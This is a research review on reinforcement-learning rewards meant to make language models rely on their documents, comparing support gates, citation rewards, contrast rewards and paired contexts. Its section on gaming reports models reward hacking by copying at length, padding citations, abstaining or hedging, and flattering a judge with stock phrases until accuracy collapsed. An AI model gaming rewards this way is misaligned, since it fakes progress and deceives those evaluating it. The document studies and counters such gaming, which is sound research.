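Even a simple reward for correct answers may teach a model to use its documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions. They then tested it on FaithEval-Counterfactual, whose passages contradict common knowledge and were not used in training. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 61.8%. Some of this gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting model had not been trained to do so and its accuracy on ordinary passages also nearly doubled. But if a model doesn't already know the answers to its training questions, reading the documents is the most reliable way to earn the reward. A developer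 can therefore make this reward more effective by removing questions that the model can answer without the documents.

### Adding a reward for support

Chen and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the cited evidence supported every claim:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × search cost

A small entailment model scores each claim from 0 to 1 against the evidence it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support term is the average score and the gate is 1. Otherwise, support is −0.5 and the gate is 0. The last two terms favour searches that return relevant text and discourage unnecessary ones.

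Leaving out the two search terms, a correct answer with three claims that score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 1.45. If one claim scores only 0.30, the same correct answer earns 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5), or −0.25, so a model can't make up for an invented claim by adding several good ones.

With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the simple reward. Without the gate but with the bonus for support, the share was 12.8%, so the gate accounted for much of the reduction.

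The gate still can't detect case D, because the clause supports the remembered answer. Chen and colleagues accept that their method enforces support, not causal influence, but they tested influence more directly by replacing the evidence the models had found with evidence for unrelated questions. The model trained only for correct answers still got 69.4% right, while the one trained with the gate got 58.5%. The gated model's lower score suggests that it depended more on its evidence. The paper also reports drops of 5 and 17 points from normal accuracy, but its normal figures are identical to the averages on the full exam sets, so these drops may compare different questions. The test doesn't show which facts the model took from the evidence, and the gated model may just have become less willing to commit to an answer when its evidence was irrelevant.

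Pham and colleagues instead rewarded support at each reasoning step. Three judge models labelled steps as faithful or unfaithful, and the team trained a reward model on 29,612 steps where the labels largely agreed. Adding the reward model's score to the task reward raised the 1.7B model's faithfulness from 63.6 to 74.6 and its score on questions that combine passages from 39.1 to 40.1. The two larger models ended only about a point more faithful than before any of this training. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the judges that labelled the data, also produced the faithfulness scores. Scores from a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern, but a Gemma model had also helped label the data. The trained models may therefore have learned partly to produce reasoning that these judges rate highly.

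Rentschler and Roberts used an even simpler judge, the model being trained. After each answer, they asked it whether the context supported the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct", and rewarded it for the log-probability of "yes" as well as for correct answers. Accuracy on FaithEval-Counterfactual rose from 61.8% to 70.4%. This gain is better evidence of use than a support score, because the passages contradict what the model is likely to have memorized. But the test had only 300 questions, so the true gain could be as small as one or two points. Average accuracy on the ordinary reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and nearly two-thirds of that loss came from one test, DROP.

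### Judges for long documents

A reward for support depends on how accurate its judge is, and a 40-page contract is much longer than the passages in these studies. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how well judge models choose the better of two answers about a long text. In two types of task, four existing judges did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but by about 4,000 tokens the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing.

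The team trained better judges in two stages. They first picked out the parts of a long text that mattered and had a strong model judge the answers from those parts alone, which made the labels easy to produce. The judge being trained then had to reach the same verdicts from the full text, which was harder. In the second stage, the team trained it to give explanations that agreed with its verdicts.

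Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on Tang and colleagues' benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe this as matching a leading commercial model, but random guessing would score 37.5. On pairs of answers about long documents, the trained Qwen judge was right 52.1% of the time. A model trained on a reward that noisy would learn very slowly, even if the errors were random, and would learn the wrong thing from any consistent error. For contracts, it is probably better to have the judge check each claim against the page it cites, as the medical reward does, although the judge would then miss an exception on another page.

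### Rewarding citations that made a difference

SelfCite, the method from Chuang and colleagues, needs no judge during training. Its reward is the sum of the drop and hold measures described earlier, which test whether the cited sentences are necessary and sufficient. In the sum, the probability with the full context cancels out:

reward = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | context without them)

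Suppose a model writes that a contract's notice period is 45 days. The model assigns this statement a probability of 0.85 when given only the notice clause, and 0.05 when given the rest of the contract without that clause. Citing the clause earns a reward of ln(0.85/0.05), or about 2.83. The probability is 0.05 when the model is given only the list of addresses, and 0.80 when given everything except the list, so citing the list earns ln(0.05/0.80), or about −2.77.

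The researchers sampled ten possible citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer that citation to its original one. They used 2,000 documents. The citations' combined score for precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations for each statement. GPT-4o calculated these scores by checking whether the citations supported the statements.

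The preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. SelfCite can therefore teach a model to cite the text that influenced it most, but it doesn't train the model to use that text more carefully. In case D, the model might give "30 days" a probability of 0.85 when given only the clause and 0.50 when given only the rest of the contract. The reward falls to about 0.53, but this is still higher than the reward for any other citation, so the model learns to cite a clause that made little difference to its answer.

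### Rewarding answers that depend on the documents

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, apply a similar contrast to the whole answer. Their training data labels the documents that support the right answer. The method removes each of these in turn and uses the removal that lowers the answer's probability most:

contrast = log *p*(answer | all documents) − log *p*(answer | documents without the key one)

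If the contract sets 45 days, the model might give that answer a probability of 0.80 with the contract and 0.05 without it, a contrast of ln 16, or about 2.77. If the contract sets the customary 30 days, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.50, a contrast of only ln 1.6, or about 0.47. The reward is weakest when the model is already likely to give the right answer without the contract, which is also when it is hardest to tell whether the model ignored the contract.

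GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a small contrast could still guide training if it differed between answers. But small differences may be noise, so Tan and colleagues set the reward to zero when the contrast is below a threshold. Repeated information also makes the contrast small, as in the earlier example of two clauses that state the same period.

The contrast can also be higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one. Suppose the contract sets 30 days' notice and allows 60 days for payment. With the contract, the model gives 30 a probability of 0.95 and 60 a probability of 0.05. Without it, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.001. The contrast is 0.17 for 30, the correct answer, and 3.91 for 60, because the model is very unlikely to answer 60 without the contract. Tan and colleagues call such answers "faithfully wrong", and in their main method they multiply the contrast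 by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The table shows their results on PRGB, a test that uses placeholders to keep the model's own knowledge from helping.

| Model | Before RL | Correct answers only | Contrast only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
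| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

Combining the two rewards beat the simple reward by one to three points. The contrast reward alone did no better than the simple reward in one of the four comparisons, although the paper claims a margin of more than three points in all four.

Tan and colleagues also subtract accuracy without documents from accuracy with them, and call the difference reference reliance. It was 55.9 points for their final model and 42.9 for a comparable Qwen model. During training, reliance grew by six points while accuracy without documents stayed about the same. Better reading would produce this result, but so could the simple reward, and the paper doesn't report reference reliance for a model trained with that reward.

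### Applying the contrast while writing

Context-aware decoding uses a similar contrast without any training. At each token, the software runs the model with and without the documents and favours the tokens that the documents made more likely:

*p*(final) ∝ *p*(with documents) × (*p*(with documents) / *p*(without documents))^α

Jin, Yang and Chen's method for switching between relying on the text and relying on memory has much the same form. Suppose the contract sets 45 days, but the model, given the contract, assigns a probability of 0.40 to 45 and 0.60 to 30. Without the contract, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80. With α set to 1, the scores are 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.05) = 3.2 for 45 and 0.60 × (0.60 / 0.80) = 0.45 for 30, so the probability of 45 rises to about 0.88.

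This decoding method can correct case C without retraining, if the user controls how the model picks tokens. It roughly doubles the computation for every answer, whereas CTRL-RAG needs extra runs only during training. It also has no answer key to check for figures taken from the wrong clause. In the example with the 60-day payment term, the same formula would raise the probability of 60 from 5% to 69%. A developer can reduce this risk by ruling out tokens that were unlikely with the documents present.

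### Pairing documents with and without the answer

Changing the documents during training is another way to separate reading from remembering. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, which pairs each question with two contexts. One contains the answer, and the other is nearly identical but lacks the key information. The model should answer when given the first and say "I don't know" when given the second. Of the 39 models tested, 35 were clearly more prone to answer without enough information than to decline when they had it.

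The rewards for training are:

| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A model that always gives the right answer from memory receives +1 and −1, for a total reward of 0. One that always abstains also receives 0, while one that reads the documents can receive 2. The penalty applies even when the remembered answer is true, so the reward penalises a way of ignoring the documents that a check for correct answers would miss.

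After training on about 4,000 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B handled both contexts correctly for 61% of questions that require combining several passages, up from 30%. On questions about a single passage, the figure rose from 40% to 75%.

But a model could earn the full reward without reading the notice period. It could check whether the contract has a notice clause, abstain if it doesn't, and otherwise answer 30 days from memory. The document would then affect whether the model answers but not what it says. A third version of the contract, with the period changed to 45 days, would expose this. The table gives the rewards for three kinds of model when the original contract sets 30 days.

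| Version of the contract | Reads the clause | Always answers 30 | Finds the clause, then answers 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 days | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Clause removed | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Changed to 45 days | +1 | 0 | 0 |

### Whether altered documents repair the signal

Altering the document also corrects CTRL-RAG's low reward for familiar facts. Changing the 30 to 45 raises the contrast for the right answer from about 0.47 to roughly 2.77, because the model can no longer predict the answer from memory. The developer already knows the new answer, so there is no need to pay anyone to label it.

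Zhang and colleagues tested on altered facts but didn't train on them. The table shows how often each model gave the answer found in the context, both when the context was true and when it contained false facts for the same questions.

| Model | True, before | True, after | Altered, before | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 86% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 86% | 18% | 46% |
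| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 81% | 37% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77% | 79% | 40% | 42% |

Training on pairs helped the two Llama models with altered facts but barely helped the Qwen models. All four still did far worse on altered contexts than on true ones. The models also abstained more often on the altered contexts, so not every failure was a remembered answer. Training on altered facts directly might close more of the gap.

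Training on edited documents would also bring new problems. A model might learn to recognise traces of editing and follow only documents that have them, so the edits have to be consistent and believable. Training on false facts could make a model more likely to follow documents that are wrong. Tan and colleagues note that their reward can penalise a true answer that contradicts a false document.

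### How models game the rewards

A model in training learns whatever raises the reward, and each of these rewards has a shortcut.

Copying raises the contrast reward, because long quotations and document numbers are very unlikely without the document. Without an adjustment for length, Tan and colleagues' model soon wrote repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens, *T*, stopped this but also held back learning, so they settled on dividing by √*T*. This reduces the incentive to copy at length but doesn't remove it. If every copied token adds 1 to the contrast, a quotation of 25 tokens gets a reward of 25/5 = 5, and one of 100 tokens gets 100/10 = 10. In practice, repeating the same passage adds less each time, because the model's earlier words make it predictable.

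Needless citations can raise SelfCite's reward. The best of ten citations tended to be slightly longer than the original, and a model trained on pairs of the two learned to cite more without improving its citations. On one set of questions, its combined citation score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations so that length no longer separated good examples from bad. The score then rose to 71.5. Using four times as much training data brought the problem back, with citations almost twice as long and a score of 64.4.

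The medical reward has a similar weakness. It scores each claim by its best citation, so extra citations can never lower the score. Chen and colleagues penalize searches to discourage extra citations. Removing the penalty raised the share of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the penalty seems to have little effect.

The easiest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to abstain too often. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained only on contexts that lacked the answer stopped answering altogether, while both Llama models, when trained only on contexts that contained it, answered every question whether or not they had the information. Training on an even mix of the two kinds of context worked best.

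Training also has to pair the same questions with both kinds of context, one that contains the answer and one that doesn't. In one experiment, every context with an answer came from questions that require combining passages, and every context without one came from single-passage questions. Llama-3.1-8B then wrongly abstained on 62% of the answerable single-passage questions. When the researchers swapped the two question types, it wrongly abstained on 96% of the answerable questions that require combining passages. The model had learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the context contained the answer.

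A model can also avoid unsupported claims by being vague, which is a milder form of abstention. Chen and colleagues report that when they doubled the weight on support, the model hedged and its accuracy fell by about a point. At the weight they chose, the model's answers had a slightly higher number of specific medical terms per sentence than those of the model trained only for correct answers, which suggests that vagueness didn't cause the low rate of unsupported claims.

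Exploiting the judge's mistakes is the hardest shortcut to prevent. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on maths problems using only a judge's ratings of whether its answers were correct. At first this worked almost as well as using the real answers, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the ratings of four judges didn't prevent the collapse, because most of them gave high scores to the same phrases. Showing the judge the real answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly enough.

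Altered contracts could supply such known answers for document use. A developer should also measure the results with a judge that had no part in the training. Chen and colleagues used a small entailment model to compute the reward and GPT-5.5 to measure the results, and had physicians check 300 claims. The physicians found nearly the same gap between the two models being compared as GPT-5.5 had, so the improvement probably isn't specific to one judge.

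### A test that would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that training can make small models depend more on their documents. Every model trained in these studies had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the scores measure whether the documents support the answer, not whether the model used them. Leading models already follow a single sentence that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give almost every time, so the open question is whether training improves how they use long, ordinary documents.

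A developer could settle this by training copies of one frontier model on the same questions with different rewards: correct answers only, correct answers with supported claims, the contrast, and contracts in three versions. An outside group would then test every copy on altered documents that the group had never released and no one had used in training. Some should be types of document that the training data lacked, such as insurance policies, and some should contain new kinds of edit, such as a changed exception instead of a changed number. The group should also make irrelevant edits as a control and remove some clauses to check whether the model abstains.

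The test has to be large because current models may rarely neglect a document. If training reduced neglect from 2% to 1% of answers, the group would need to test each copy on about 2,300 altered documents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If the copy trained on three versions followed the new edits more often than the other copies did, that would show that training can reward real use of sources, even where a model could have answered the original question correctly without using the document. If it improved only on edits like those in its training, it would have learned to handle altered contracts rather than to use its sources. If the copy trained only for correct answers did just as well, developers could focus on finding questions that their models can't answer from memory.
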